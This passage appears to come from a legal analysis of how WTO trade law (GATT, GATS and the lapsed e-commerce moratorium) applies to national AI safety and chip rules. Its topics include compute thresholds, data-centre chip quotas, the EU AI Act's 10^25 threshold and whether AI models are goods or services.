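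| Limits on training runs | Thresholds that trigger extra duties, at 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in a California law of 2025 | A hard cap on the size of a run |
| Location verification in chips | No general duty on chips sold at home | The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, which concerns exported chips |

Most countries import nearly all their advanced chips, so each of these rules could reduce imports. Under the 1984 panel's reasoning, that effect alone does not bring them under Article XI:1.

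A data-centre licence governs a building and its operator, but it can still fall under Article III:4 because it affects the "use" of chips. A licence about fire safety, security or electricity should be compatible with that article if its terms do not depend on where the chips come from. A licence that required the operator to buy half its chips from domestic manufacturers by the third year would be almost identical to India's local-purchase rule. The operator's agreement to the condition would not be a defence.

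The same reasoning covers a state that excludes foreign chips by telling private data centres to buy domestic ones. The chips can still enter the country, so this is an internal measure, and almost certainly unlawful unless an exception applies. An order to customs to refuse the chips would fall under Article XI:1. Article III lets a government favour domestic chips when its agencies buy them for governmental purposes and not for commercial resale, so it does not stop a government from requiring a ministry's own data centre to buy them.

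Customer checks have the weakest connection with GATT. They regulate a service and its buyers, and the service can be supplied without importing or transferring a chip. If a cloud provider must check foreign customers more closely than domestic ones, Article III does not protect those customers, because it applies "not … to foreign persons or firms but to imported products", as the 1984 panel put it. Their government would have to rely on GATS instead.

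A cap on training runs falls under Article III, even though it sounds like a quantitative restriction, because Article XI:1 concerns quantities of goods that cross a border. A rule that no developer may use more than a given number of operations on one model limits what people do with chips they already have, whoever made them. If a ministry pursued the same aim by rationing how many foreign chips each developer may import, that would be a quota, and Article XI:1 would apply.

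Location verification is a feature of the chip, which lets someone check roughly where it is. If a government required it in every advanced chip sold at home, customs could refuse chips without it and the rule would stay internal under the note. A country with no chip industry has a difficulty here, because the asbestos panel could point out that the French ban had itself ended French production. A country that never made advanced chips cannot use that argument, and an exporter may claim that no like domestic product exists for the rule to bind. The better view is probably that a rule worded to cover any chip, from any source, already binds the domestic manufacturer that might appear next year. No panel has had to decide the point. (The American bill would require the feature in chips that leave the country, and export rules raise separate issues.)

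### Rules about how a model was trained

Many proposed safety rules concern what a developer did before the product existed, such as which data and how much compute it used and how well it guarded the weights. An exporter can object that these rules regulate a process rather than a product, so the note does not cover them and a refusal at the border is an import ban.

The objection comes from a 1991 dispute over tuna. The United States banned tuna from Mexico because the Mexican fleet's fishing methods killed too many dolphins, and it defended the embargo as border enforcement of rules that also bound American boats. The panel held that the note covers only measures that apply to "the product as such", and that the American law did not regulate the sale of tuna or affect tuna as a product. The embargo therefore fell under Article XI. The panel relied on an analogy with border charges, which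 a country may use to match its domestic taxes on products but not its taxes on producers.

There are good replies to this, though some are stronger than others. The GATT members never adopted the tuna report, and as the asbestos panel pointed out, an unadopted report has no legal status, although later panels may find its reasoning useful. Two more unadopted reports took up the same issue in 1994, so the idea has persisted to some degree without becoming law.

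The facts also differ. Harm to dolphins during fishing does not change the tuna, but training determines the weights, which determine what the robot does. A rule against training on instructions for making weapons, for example, changes the imported product. Rules of this kind may well satisfy even the tuna panel's test.

How a rule is drafted also affects its classification. The tuna panel stressed that the American law did not regulate sales. A rule that nobody may sell a robot without a licence regulates sales directly, even if getting the licence depends on how the robot's AI was trained. The 1989 patent panel, whose report the members did adopt, applied Article III:4 to procedures directed mostly at persons, because those procedures affected the sale of imported goods. In 2014 the Appellate Body reviewed the EU's ban on seal products under Article III:4, among other provisions, although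 the ban's exceptions depended on who had hunted the seals and why.

The objection still has some force against conditions that do not affect the product itself. A developer's energy use, its data workers' pay and its server-room security may all be legitimate concerns, but laboratories that differ on all three could produce identical robots. If a panel followed the tuna reasoning, a refusal on these grounds would breach Article XI:1, and the government would have to rely on an exception.

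Compute thresholds are a harder case. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, so a regulator can present the threshold as a rough measure of what the product can do. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a foreign developer whose model exceeds the threshold may be able to point to a domestic model below it that does the same things.

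## Whether an AI model is a good or a service

Customs duties, quantitative restrictions and internal measures all apply to goods. The examples so far have either put the AI model inside a robot or assumed for convenience that a model is a good. If a model is a service, these three GATT classes do not apply to it, and a government's obligations to foreign developers depend mostly on the commitments in its GATS schedule.

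No WTO panel has ruled on whether an AI model is a good or a service. In *生成式人工智能对跨境数字贸易国际法规制的挑战与中国因应*, an article on generative AI, 陈 (2025), a researcher at Tsinghua University's law school, reads the case law as requiring a separate decision for each measure. 陈 would classify models by the substance of the transaction, which in practice depends on how the model reaches the customer.

### A model built into a device

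A household robot that stores its model's weights on an internal chip is almost certainly a good, including the model. The closest ruling is *China – Publications*, which the WTO Appellate Body issued in 2009.

China let only one state-owned company import foreign films for cinemas, although it had promised on joining the WTO to open up the right to import goods. China argued that the promise did not cover films because the company was importing content and the right to show it, which are services, and the reel was incidental. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that content and the physical object that carries it can together form a good. It also pointed out that China's own tariff schedule listed exposed cinema film as a good.

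So a robot can be a good even if nearly all its value comes from its model, just as a reel is a good even though nearly all its value comes from the film. 陈 also puts models fixed in chips, cars and robots under GATT, because they work as part of the hardware. But 陈 suggests that GATS may fit better where the service is worth far more than the object carrying it, which is hard to reconcile with the film ruling.

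Many devices carry only part of the model they use. A robot might walk and grip using a small onboard model and send difficult questions to its maker's servers abroad. The robot is a good, and the answers are a service. The Appellate Body has accepted since the 1990s that one measure can fall under both GATT and GATS, for example when it involves "a service supplied in conjunction with a particular good". If a government banned robots that connect to foreign models, a complainant could challenge the ban under GATT for its effect on robots and under GATS for its effect on the connection.

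### A model reached through an API

The case for calling an AI model a service is strongest when customers use it by subscription and never hold a copy, so they can't run it after the subscription ends. 陈 treats this kind of access as a computing and information service that people consume across borders.

*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* (2026), an article in the Journal of World Trade, rejects a general "goods" label for generative AI as a whole as "legally and strategically untenable". It starts from a services framework instead and looks for conflicts between national AI rules and two treaties, GATS and the WTO agreement on intellectual property. It calls the classification a strategic choice because it determines which rules apply and how far national regulations may diverge.

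Some writers, as 陈 notes, argue that data flows are goods. The usual analogy is with electricity, which is intangible but has its own heading in the international customs nomenclature. The analogy does little to show that a model offered through an API is a good. Even if its answers were goods, like units of electricity, the model itself would stay on the developer's servers, as a power station stays where it is.

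Governments also have reasons to prefer one label. 陈 advises China to resist any single classification, partly because classifying all generative AI as a service would directly subject Chinese rules on data exports and algorithmic transparency to GATS duties. A state that listed many service sectors in its GATS commitments in the 1990s may likewise prefer GATT, while one that listed almost none will readily call every model a service.

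Even if the API counts as a service, it is unclear which kind of service it is. Most members followed a list, known as W/120, that divides services into 12 sectors and more than 150 subsectors. 陈's provisional table classifies text generators and coding tools as computer services, image generators as audiovisual services, and supply-chain models as management consulting. An "AI doctor" could be a medical service, a telecommunications service or online content. Since members make promises sector by sector, the same general-purpose model could be protected when it writes code but not when it generates images.

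### Weights downloaded as a file

Downloaded weights are the hardest case. The customer gets a complete copy, can run it offline for years and can pass it on, which is more typical of a good than a service. If the developer mailed the same file on a disc, the disc would be a good under the film ruling. It seems odd for the legal classification of an identical file to depend on how it was delivered.

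On the other hand, a file sent electronically does not pass through customs, and the tariff heading for recorded discs covers the discs, not such files. The nearest authority also points towards GATS. In another part of *China – Publications*, the Appellate Body reviewed Chinese rules that barred companies with foreign investment, but not domestic companies, from distributing music electronically. China argued that the entry "sound recording distribution services" in its GATS schedule covered only discs and tapes.

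The Appellate Body ruled that China's entry on distributing sound recordings covered electronic distribution too. China had listed physical distribution under a separate sector, so it would hardly have needed this entry if it covered only discs. The neighbouring entry, on videos, included entertainment software, which companies can sell on disc or transmit electronically. China's rules therefore breached national treatment under GATS Article XVII.

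This does not fully settle the matter for weights, because the dispute was about the wording of one country's schedule and nobody had asked for a ruling on whether a music file is a good. The Appellate Body remarked in passing that the word "product" can refer to tangible and intangible goods as well as to services. The ruling established that distributing a file can be a service, which leaves some room to argue that the file itself is also a good. GATS probably governs the download, but this is much less certain than for an API.

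Whether a model is a good or a service matters for open-weight models. Suppose a domestic cloud company downloads a foreign developer's weights and sells access to the model from its own servers, and the government forbids this. Because the company is domestic, GATS may not protect it. The developer's home state would have to argue that the ban affects the developer's own distribution of weights. If weights are goods, the home state's complaint is simpler, because GATT Article III:4 protects the "use" of an imported product whoever the user is.

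### How GATS differs from GATT

GATS applies to any measure affecting trade in services, even if the measure mainly regulates something else. It recognises four ways of supplying a service across borders:

- from one country into another, as with a foreign API (lawyers call this mode 1)
- to a customer who travels abroad
- through a local branch or subsidiary
- by sending staff

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on AI and trade law, Soprana (2022) concludes that GATS covers an AI-specific policy to the extent that the policy affects trade in services, though it is hard to predict how strong the resulting duties would be because the classification of AI services is uncertain.

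GATS has no counterpart to GATT Articles II and XI, and so no separate regime for border measures. The questions in the previous two sections, about whether a charge arises on entry or whether customs is only enforcing an internal rule, therefore do not matter here. The same articles apply whether a government blocks a foreign API at the network level, refuses the developer a licence or fines local firms that resell access.

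Most-favoured-nation treatment covers all services, apart from exemptions that a member recorded. A member owes market access (Article XVI) and national treatment (Article XVII) only in the sectors listed in its schedule. It makes a separate entry there for each of the four modes of supply, where "None" means that it keeps no limits and so promises full access, and "Unbound" means that it promises nothing.

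National treatment works much as it does for goods, and finding the "like" domestic service raises difficulties similar to those the next section covers. Market access has no real equivalent in Article III of GATT. Article XVI of GATS lists six kinds of limit that a member may not impose in a sector it has listed unless it reserved the right. Four are quantitative, such as a cap on the number of suppliers or on the total number of service operations. The others concern the legal form a supplier must take and the share of foreign capital. Such a cap is generally thought to be unlawful even if it restricts domestic companies just as much.

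### A total ban as a zero quota

In *US – Gambling*, Antigua and Barbuda, whose companies sold online betting to Americans, challenged US laws against remote gambling. The United States had listed "other recreational services (except sporting)" among its service commitments and argued that the word "sporting" excluded gambling. In 2005 the WTO Appellate Body found the wording ambiguous and turned to the W/120 list and the United Nations product classification behind it. The UN classification puts gambling under other recreational services, not sporting ones. The United States had therefore promised access to its gambling market, and its entry of "None" for cross-border supply meant that it had reserved no limits on that access.

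The United States replied that its laws contained no quota, since they mentioned no number. The Appellate Body held that a limit of zero is still a quantitative limit. It noted that a 1993 guide for the negotiators had itself described a nationality requirement for suppliers as "equivalent to zero quota". The three federal laws at issue thus breached both the rule against limiting the number of suppliers, in Article XVI:2(a), and the rule against limiting the quantity of services, in Article XVI:2(c). (The United States did have a defence under the GATS general exceptions, which a later section discusses.)

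*Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* (Irwin and Weiler 2008) points out that a similar law on goods would have come under GATT Article III. The difference is large for safety law. France could ban asbestos without breaching Article III if imports fared no worse than domestic products. Under the gambling ruling, a ban on a listed service is itself a breach, even if it also applies to domestic suppliers.

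The EU AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, such as some forms of manipulation and social scoring. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, found that these prohibitions could conflict with the EU's commitments.

Many trade lawyers think the gambling ruling went too far. In *A Gambling Paradox*, Regan (2007) imagines one law that forbids remote gambling whoever supplies it and another that forbids it only when the supplier is foreign. The second law plainly breaches national treatment, but the Appellate Body did not distinguish between the two when it discussed market access. Regan thinks a ban that binds everyone is not a quota in the ordinary sense, and that treating it as one will make governments less willing to list sectors. He seems right about the ordinary meaning, but a panel would still start from the Appellate Body's reading.

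Regan does not think the ruling threatens licences based on quality. A driving test for taxi drivers reduces the number of drivers but sets no limit on how many there may be. The same should hold for a deployment licence that any developer can get by passing a safety evaluation, although Article VI of GATS requires a member to run such a scheme reasonably and impartially in listed sectors. A scheme that will license only five developers, however, is a quota.

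Two gaps in Article XVI matter for AI. First, the panel in the gambling case found that state laws aimed at gamblers rather than betting companies did not limit market access, and the Appellate Body left the point undecided. A law that forbids residents to use a model is therefore harder to attack under Article XVI than one that forbids a developer to offer it. Second, a footnote to Article XVI:2(c) excludes measures that limit "inputs for the supply of services", and a cap on the compute that a developer may use for training looks like such a measure.

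### One ban in two countries

Suppose a government forbids anyone to offer API access to AI models run by companies headquartered abroad, but lets domestic developers keep selling access to theirs.

Country A has listed computer services in its schedule, with no limitations on market access or national treatment for cross-border supply. It might argue that nobody had generative AI in mind when it wrote the entry. China made a similar argument about online music, and the Appellate Body replied that the terms in China's schedule were "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". Country A has a better argument if the model mostly makes images or gives medical advice, because those services may belong to sectors it never listed.

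For a text or coding model, the ban fairly clearly breaches Article XVI, because it reduces cross-border supply by foreign developers to zero, and Article XVII if the foreign and domestic services are like, because it leaves the market to domestic rivals. Country A would have to rely on an exception.

Country B has not listed computer services, so it has promised neither market access nor national treatment. The same ban is lawful, even if Country B openly says it wants to protect its own developers. But without an exception, it may not shut out developers from one WTO member while admitting those from another.

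The table shows how far the results differ for other rules, before any exception.

| Rule on AI models offered through an API | Country A (listed, no limits) | Country B (not listed) |
|---|---|---|
| No foreign developers | Breaches Articles XVI and XVII | Lawful |
| No developers from one named WTO member | Breaches both, and most-favoured-nation treatment | Breaches most-favoured-nation treatment |
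| No models of a certain type, domestic or foreign | Breaches Article XVI under the gambling ruling, though Regan disagrees | Lawful |
| Licences for five developers at most | Breaches Article XVI | Lawful |
| A licence for any developer that passes a safety test | Lawful if foreign developers fare no worse | Lawful if all members' developers face the same terms |

A country that wrote "Unbound" for cross-border supply and "None" for local subsidiaries may block an API that a developer runs from abroad, but must let the developer set up a company in the country and serve customers from there.

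### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

For most of the internet's commercial history, governments did not have to decide whether a download was a dutiable good, because WTO members declared in 1998 that they would not impose customs duties on electronic transmissions and regularly renewed that promise. This e-commerce moratorium ruled out tariffs and other customs-related charges, according to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026). PwC (2026) lists software and audiovisual content among the things it covered.

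The moratorium lapsed on 30 March 2026, after ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, failed to extend it. The chair said they "ran out of time" (Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban*, 2026). The underlying dispute was over the length of the extension, with the United States among those wanting a longer one, and it became linked to a wider argument about WTO reform (Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*).

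The General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, met on 5 and 6 October and again made no decision on the moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. The next ministerial conference is not due until 2028 (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026).

In April, 23 WTO members said they would continue not to charge each other customs duties on electronic transmissions (ICC, 2026). In May, the United States and 18 others, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, made a similar pledge for an unspecified period (Digital Watch, *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*).

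A larger group has a full treaty, the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which bars the parties from charging customs duties on what their people and companies send one another electronically. Its sponsors hope to bring it into force by mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026). It had 67 participants by July 2026, but adding it to the WTO's rules requires consensus, which other members have blocked.

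Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan objects to the use of the WTO's secretariat and director-general for a treaty that the membership has not accepted, but not to the agreement's content. The United States insists that the deal is "not a WTO agreement". It is therefore doubtful that a party could enforce the ban on duties through the ordinary WTO dispute system.

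### What a border charge on a model would look like now

Suppose a country that has joined neither the pledges nor the agreement announces a 10 per cent duty on foreign AI. Little has changed for the robot, because the duty is an ordinary tariff on a physical product, which the moratorium never covered. The duty can't exceed the country's bound rate for that kind of robot.

To collect a duty on a foreign model sold through an API, the government would have to take the money from the customer's bank or make foreign developers register and pay. A 10 per cent duty would raise the price of a $20 monthly subscription to $22, while a domestic rival's would still cost $20. GATS contains no tariff ceilings, so a panel would probably treat the duty as less favourable treatment of a foreign service. If the country has listed the sector in its GATS schedule with no limits, even a 1 per cent duty breaches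 Article XVII. If it has not listed the sector, it may set any rate, provided that developers from every member pay the same.

Downloaded weights raise the classification question again. If the download is a service, the analysis is the same as for the API. If the file is a good, Article II caps the duty only for products that the country's tariff schedule describes. A panel might decide that the heading for recorded discs extends to a file without a disc, in which case the bound rate for discs would apply. Otherwise there may be no ceiling. Many open-weight models are free, so a 10 per cent duty on them would raise no revenue. The government would have to charge a fixed sum per download instead, which would require someone to count the downloads.

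A country that has made one of the pledges would also find it hard to impose duties on outsiders. Exempting American developers while charging Indian ones would very likely breach most-favoured-nation treatment under GATT or GATS, unless an exception applied, such as the one for free trade agreements. The pledge therefore comes close to exempting every WTO member. Some bilateral trade agreements contain similar bans, and PwC thinks countries are unlikely to introduce many new duties in the short term.

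## When a safety rule treats foreign products less favourably

An order to buy local chips plainly breaches national treatment. Whether a neutral safety rule that falls mainly on foreign developers also does so is harder to decide and depends on the wording of Article III:4.

### What a complainant has to prove

Article III:4 entitles imports to "treatment no less favorable than that accorded to like products of national origin" (quoted in Du 2015). In *Korea – Beef* (2000), the Appellate Body set out three elements that a complainant must show. The imported and domestic products must be like, the measure must be a law, regulation or requirement affecting their internal sale or use, and the imports must receive less favourable treatment.

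Governments seldom win by arguing that a rule does not affect sale or use. In 1958 a GATT panel condemned cheap Italian loans to farmers who bought Italian tractors. Farmers remained free to buy foreign tractors, but the loans changed the conditions of competition. The EU AI Act clearly affects sales, since its rules on general-purpose models apply once a company offers a model in the EU by API, download or cloud service, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. (For a model reached through an API, the claim would probably rest on GATS, where the Appellate Body also looks at the conditions of competition.)

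Article III:1 sets out the aim of the whole article, which is that governments should not apply internal taxes and rules "so as to afford protection to domestic production". The Appellate Body held in *EC – Bananas III* (1997) that a complainant under Article III:4 does not have to prove protection separately. But the phrase guides how panels read the other words of Article III:4. For example, they take "like" products to mean competing products, because a rule can protect a domestic product only from its competitors.

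For taxes on products that compete but are not similar enough to count as "like", protection of domestic production must be shown separately. Chile taxed spirits at 27 per cent up to 35 degrees of alcohol, then added 4 percentage points for each further degree, up to 47 per cent above 39 degrees. About three quarters of Chilean production paid the lowest rate, and about 95 per cent of competing imports paid the highest. Chile pointed out that the law did not mention origin and that most of the spirits in the top bracket were Chilean. It still lost in 1999, because the Appellate Body infers protection from a measure's design and structure, regardless of what ministers intended.

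A legislature could set a training-compute threshold just above the largest domestic model. This would help a complainant under Article III:4 show that imports fared worse, though the panel would not need to find that the threshold was protective.

### How panels decide whether products are like

Panels usually compare the products' physical properties, end uses, consumers' tastes and tariff classification. A GATT working party proposed most of this list in 1970, and Japan's trade ministry, METI, describes GATT panels as using similar criteria. These criteria are only tools for judging how closely the products compete.

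The leading case is *EC – Asbestos*, on France's asbestos ban. Canada argued that chrysotile asbestos was "like" the cellulose, glass and polyvinyl alcohol fibres used in its place. The panel agreed and refused to consider the cancer risk. It reasoned that GATT already has an exception for health measures, which would be largely redundant if health also counted under Article III.

The Appellate Body reversed this in 2001. It treated the fibres' capacity to cause cancer as a physical property because that capacity comes from their microscopic structure. The risk also affects demand, because a manufacturer of cement sheets has to consider its customers' fears and possible lawsuits. Where two products differ this much physically, the complainant has a heavy burden to prove that they compete, and Canada had offered no evidence on consumers' tastes. Its claim therefore failed without any need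 to compare the treatment of imported and domestic goods. One of the three members who heard the appeal would have declared the fibres unlike outright because of the evidence on cancer.

A health risk helps determine whether two products are "like" through its effect on the product and the market, so a government can't make them unlike just by calling one dangerous.

### Is a dangerous model like a weaker one?

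Suppose two household robots differ only in their AI models. One model can coach a novice through making a nerve agent, and the other cannot. A government bans the first robot.

The robots share a tariff heading and nearly all their everyday uses. On physical properties, the government can argue that the dangerous ability lies in the model's weights, as the cancer risk lay in the fibre in the asbestos case. The comparison is imperfect because asbestos harms people who saw or drill it in the ordinary way, while the robot does harm only if somebody makes a harmful request and its safeguards fail. International bodies had also acknowledged the danger of asbestos for decades before the case, and a government will rarely have evidence of that quality about a new model.

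Consumers' tastes are a bigger problem for the government. People who work or live with asbestos have reason to avoid it, but the buyer of a household robot has little reason to care that a stranger could use the robot's AI model to make a weapon. Buyers also switch readily between models of different strength. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, July 2026) reported that companies were replacing premium models with cheaper Chinese ones, and that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI systems.

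A complainant may not need to show that the products compete across the whole market. In a 2012 ruling on clove cigarettes, the Appellate Body accepted that competition within one segment can be enough, and the government in that case had focused on young smokers. *Questions on Impact of Cloves on GATT National Treatment* (2012), a blog post on the ruling, raises the worry that complainants will look for whichever consumers do not care about the difference between the products. A state defending an AI rule would face the same tactic, and software companies that buy on price would be the obvious segment to choose.

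So the two robots are probably "like products". The government would have a stronger case if its rule relied on a direct test of the dangerous ability, or if buyers became legally liable for misuse and began to avoid models that have it. Its case would be weaker if the rule relied on general capability or training compute, because many models above and below such a threshold are equally harmless or equally dangerous.

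The Appellate Body said in *EC – Asbestos* that governments may distinguish between like products, as long as imports as a group are treated no less favourably than like domestic products as a group. If the ban on dangerous robots affects foreign and domestic manufacturers in similar proportions, it complies with Article III:4.

### What counts as less favourable treatment

From 1990, Korea made most shops choose between selling Korean beef and selling imported beef. In *Korea – Beef*, the Appellate Body rejected the panel's view that separate sales channels were unlawful in themselves. It held that a measure treats imports less favourably if it worsens their conditions of competition, whether or not it applies different rules to them.

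Korea lost on that test too. Almost all existing butchers kept to Korean beef, so imports largely disappeared from the shops where people normally bought meat. Roughly 5,000 shops sold imported beef and 45,000 sold Korean beef. Korea argued that the shopkeepers had made this choice themselves, but the Appellate Body pointed out that the law had forced them to choose between the two.

The ruling helps with the one part of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models that refers to origin. Developers established outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, while European developers need not. This is formally different treatment, but a representative costs little compared with a large model and gives regulators the kind of contact they already have with a local company. The requirement seems unlikely to change who wins customers.

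In *EC – Seal Products* (2014), by contrast, a measure breached Article III:4 despite its neutral wording. The EU had banned seal products but exempted those from indigenous hunts and from small hunts that manage marine resources. The breach lay in the marine-management exemption. Any country's hunters could in principle meet its conditions, but the panel found that virtually all seal products from within the EU were likely to qualify and that the vast majority from Canada and Norway were not.

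### Whether a legitimate purpose counts at this stage

On appeal in the seal case, the EU argued that harm to imports should not count as less favourable treatment if it stems only from a legitimate regulatory distinction. Panels already apply such a test to technical regulations under the TBT Agreement. *The Interpretation of ‘Treatment No Less Favourable’ Under Article III:4* compares the two readings.

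The Appellate Body refused to apply the TBT test under GATT. GATT has a list of general exceptions for legitimate aims, but the TBT Agreement does not, so its non-discrimination duty itself has to allow for them. The EU objected that the GATT list is closed, so a government with a legitimate but unlisted aim could comply with the TBT Agreement and still lose under GATT. The Appellate Body answered that the EU had not named any such aim.

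The EU's position has some merit. The words "so as to afford protection" in Article III:1 seem to describe a purpose, and it is odd to call a rule discriminatory if nobody designed it to protect local industry. Some GATT panels in the 1990s looked at a measure's aim as well as its effects. The Appellate Body rejected that approach in 1996, but writers still disagree about how much of it survived. Beckford (2020), in *National Treatment in the WTO*, calls it extreme to say that regulatory purpose became entirely irrelevant.

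For an AI regulator, whether a rule's purpose counts under Article III:4 mostly affects who has to prove what. If it does count, the complainant must show that the safety rationale does not explain the burden on imports. If purpose counts only under the exceptions, the complainant can win the Article III:4 stage on market effects alone, and the government must then justify its rule under a stricter test. Since 2014, a panel would very likely take the second approach.

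### The EU's 10^25 threshold

The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk is a good test of these rulings, because it is neutral on its face and most of the models it covers are foreign. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities". The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the developer's extra duties as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing risks, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

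A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, but under the European Commission's *Article 52* it may contest the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could do so for ESM3, an American protein-design model that used only 10^24 operations.

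The research group Epoch AI has made the most detailed public count of models above the line. Its *Data on AI Models* listed over 30 by June 2025, and the 33 it names can be sorted by the developer's home country. Epoch AI also counts the wider group of "large-scale" models by country, as of September 2025. The last column below divides one count by the other.

| Developer's home | Models above 10^25 | Large-scale models | Share above the line |
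|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 320 | About 8% |
| China | 4 | 169 | About 2% |
| European Union | 2, both French | 45 | About 4% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | Not compared | Not compared |

These figures are rough. Epoch estimates the compute of many models from their test scores, and it found 22 more that might be over the line. It attributes Google DeepMind's models to both the United States and Britain, but the table counts those above the line as American, which probably overstates the American share.

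Foreign models make up 31 of the 33 burdened models, or 94 per cent, a figure any complainant would emphasise. The last column shows a much smaller difference, with European developers about half as likely as American ones to have a model above the line and about twice as likely as Chinese ones.

The numbers have grown since. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. A chart by the commentator Poleg, which runs to August 2026, shows that American and Chinese developers still account for nearly all the training compute of frontier models.

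Updating the compute threshold could make the legal position worse. Training compute for the largest systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which also reports a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26. On Epoch's 2025 list, that change would release both French models, all four Chinese models and the Saudi model, leaving only American models above the threshold. Even if the reason for the change were entirely technical, a complainant would have a far stronger case against the new threshold than against the old one.

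### A worked example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. A country puts extra requirements on all models above a compute threshold, and all the models on sale there are like products.

| Invented market | Foreign models on sale | Foreign models above the line | Domestic models on sale | Domestic models above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | 160 | 16 (10%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
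| Market B | 40 | 16 (40%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |

In both markets, 16 of the 18 burdened models (89 per cent) are foreign. In Market A this is only because most models on sale are foreign. A foreign model there is no more likely to bear the duties than a domestic one, so the claim should fail. In Market B a foreign model is four times as likely as a domestic one to bear them, which gives the complainant some basis for a claim.

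Counting models may also mislead. Suppose that in Market B the two burdened domestic models earn 75 per cent of domestic revenue, while the 16 burdened foreign models earn 80 per cent of foreign revenue. The duties then cover nearly the same share of domestic and foreign revenue. Each side would probably present the measure that favoured it, and panels have no fixed formula for choosing between them.

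### Why a skewed share may not be enough

Even in Market B, the government could argue that the skew has nothing to do with origin. Its best authority is a 2005 ruling on cigarettes. The Dominican Republic required every importer and domestic manufacturer to post a bond of 5 million pesos. Honduras complained that the bond cost importers more per cigarette because they sold fewer. The Appellate Body rejected the claim because the difference came from the importers' market share, not the foreign origin of their cigarettes.

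The EU could similarly argue that American developers exceed its compute threshold more often because they have more money and more chips, and that a European company that trained a model with as much compute would have the same duties.

Later rulings have narrowed this defence. In the clove cigarette case, the Appellate Body held that complainants do not always have to rule out causes unrelated to origin, and that a genuine relationship between the rule and the harm to imports is enough. In Market B the relationship is easy to find, because the rule imposes the duties and decides which models bear them. It is unclear how a panel would treat a threshold that foreign companies cross because they invest more. This may be the most important open question about compute thresholds under Article III:4.

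The complainant must also show that the duties matter commercially. If testing a model adds only a tiny fraction to the cost of training it, the duties may hardly change the conditions of competition. The complainant need not prove lost sales, but evidence that developers had delayed European launches or withheld features because of the duties would greatly strengthen its case.

The timing of a change to the threshold could also help a complaining country. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 had led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold. If the EU changed it to catch one foreign competitor, a panel might well treat the change as evidence of how the rule is designed to work.

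### Rules that name a country

Some governments restrict AI products because of where they come from. In February 2025, Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, and Taiwan restricted official use of them at about the same time. A wider ban on selling any Chinese model to anyone would be easy to challenge. When a measure distinguishes products only by origin, panels presume that like products exist without working through the four criteria. The harm to competition would also be obvious, so the government would have to rely on an exception, probably the one for security.

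Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek in January 2025 because of how the company handled Italian users' data. The order targeted one company, but the law behind it applies to every company. To prove discrimination, China would have to show that the authority treated comparable domestic or other foreign developers more leniently.

China's own measures on AI chips are more extensive. Press reports in November 2025 said that officials had issued guidance excluding foreign AI chips from new data centres with any state funding and instructing early-stage projects to remove those already installed. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip makers and so has an interest in the matter, told the US government that China had also required data centres to use at least 50 per cent domestic chips. It listed local targets for self-sufficiency in AI chips,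 including 100 per cent in Beijing and 70 per cent in Shanghai by 2027.

Such a compulsory quota probably breaches Article III:4, as India's local-purchase rule for carmakers did. Article III:5 also forbids internal rules that require a given proportion of a product to come from domestic sources. The subsidies for buying domestic processors that the association reports in Beijing closely resemble Italy's loans for buying Italian tractors.

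China could answer that targets and guidance are not binding. A GATT panel rejected that argument from Japan in 1988, finding that Japan's informal guidance to its chip makers on export prices had the same effect as a binding rule. Proving what China's guidance contains may be harder. The association cites official documents for most of the local targets but relies on newspaper reports for the national quota.

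### When the government is the buyer

Article III:8(a) exempts government procurement from Article III. The exemption covers "products purchased for governmental purposes and not with a view to commercial resale", provided they are not bought for use in producing goods for sale.

Whether the exemption covers a state-funded data centre depends on who buys the chips and why:

- A ministry that buys chips for a data centre running its own tax records is exempt.
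- A private company that builds a data centre with a state grant and rents it to businesses is not. The buyer is not a government agency, and the purpose is commercial.
- A ministry that rents computing from a private company, on condition that the company uses domestic chips, is probably not exempt either.

The reasoning in the last case comes from two renewable energy disputes. Ontario bought electricity from generators that used locally made equipment, and India later ran a similar scheme for solar cells. The Appellate Body held in 2013 and 2016 that the procurement exemption did not apply, because the governments bought electricity but discriminated against foreign equipment. The same reasoning applies to a ministry that rents computing, because it does not buy the chips.

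The Semiconductor Industry Association argues that the government procurement exemption does not cover China's state-owned companies when they act commercially. China accepted something close to this when it joined the WTO in 2001, agreeing that these companies' purchases of goods to supply services for commercial sale would not count as government procurement. A state-owned cloud company's purchases for data centres it rents out fit that description well.

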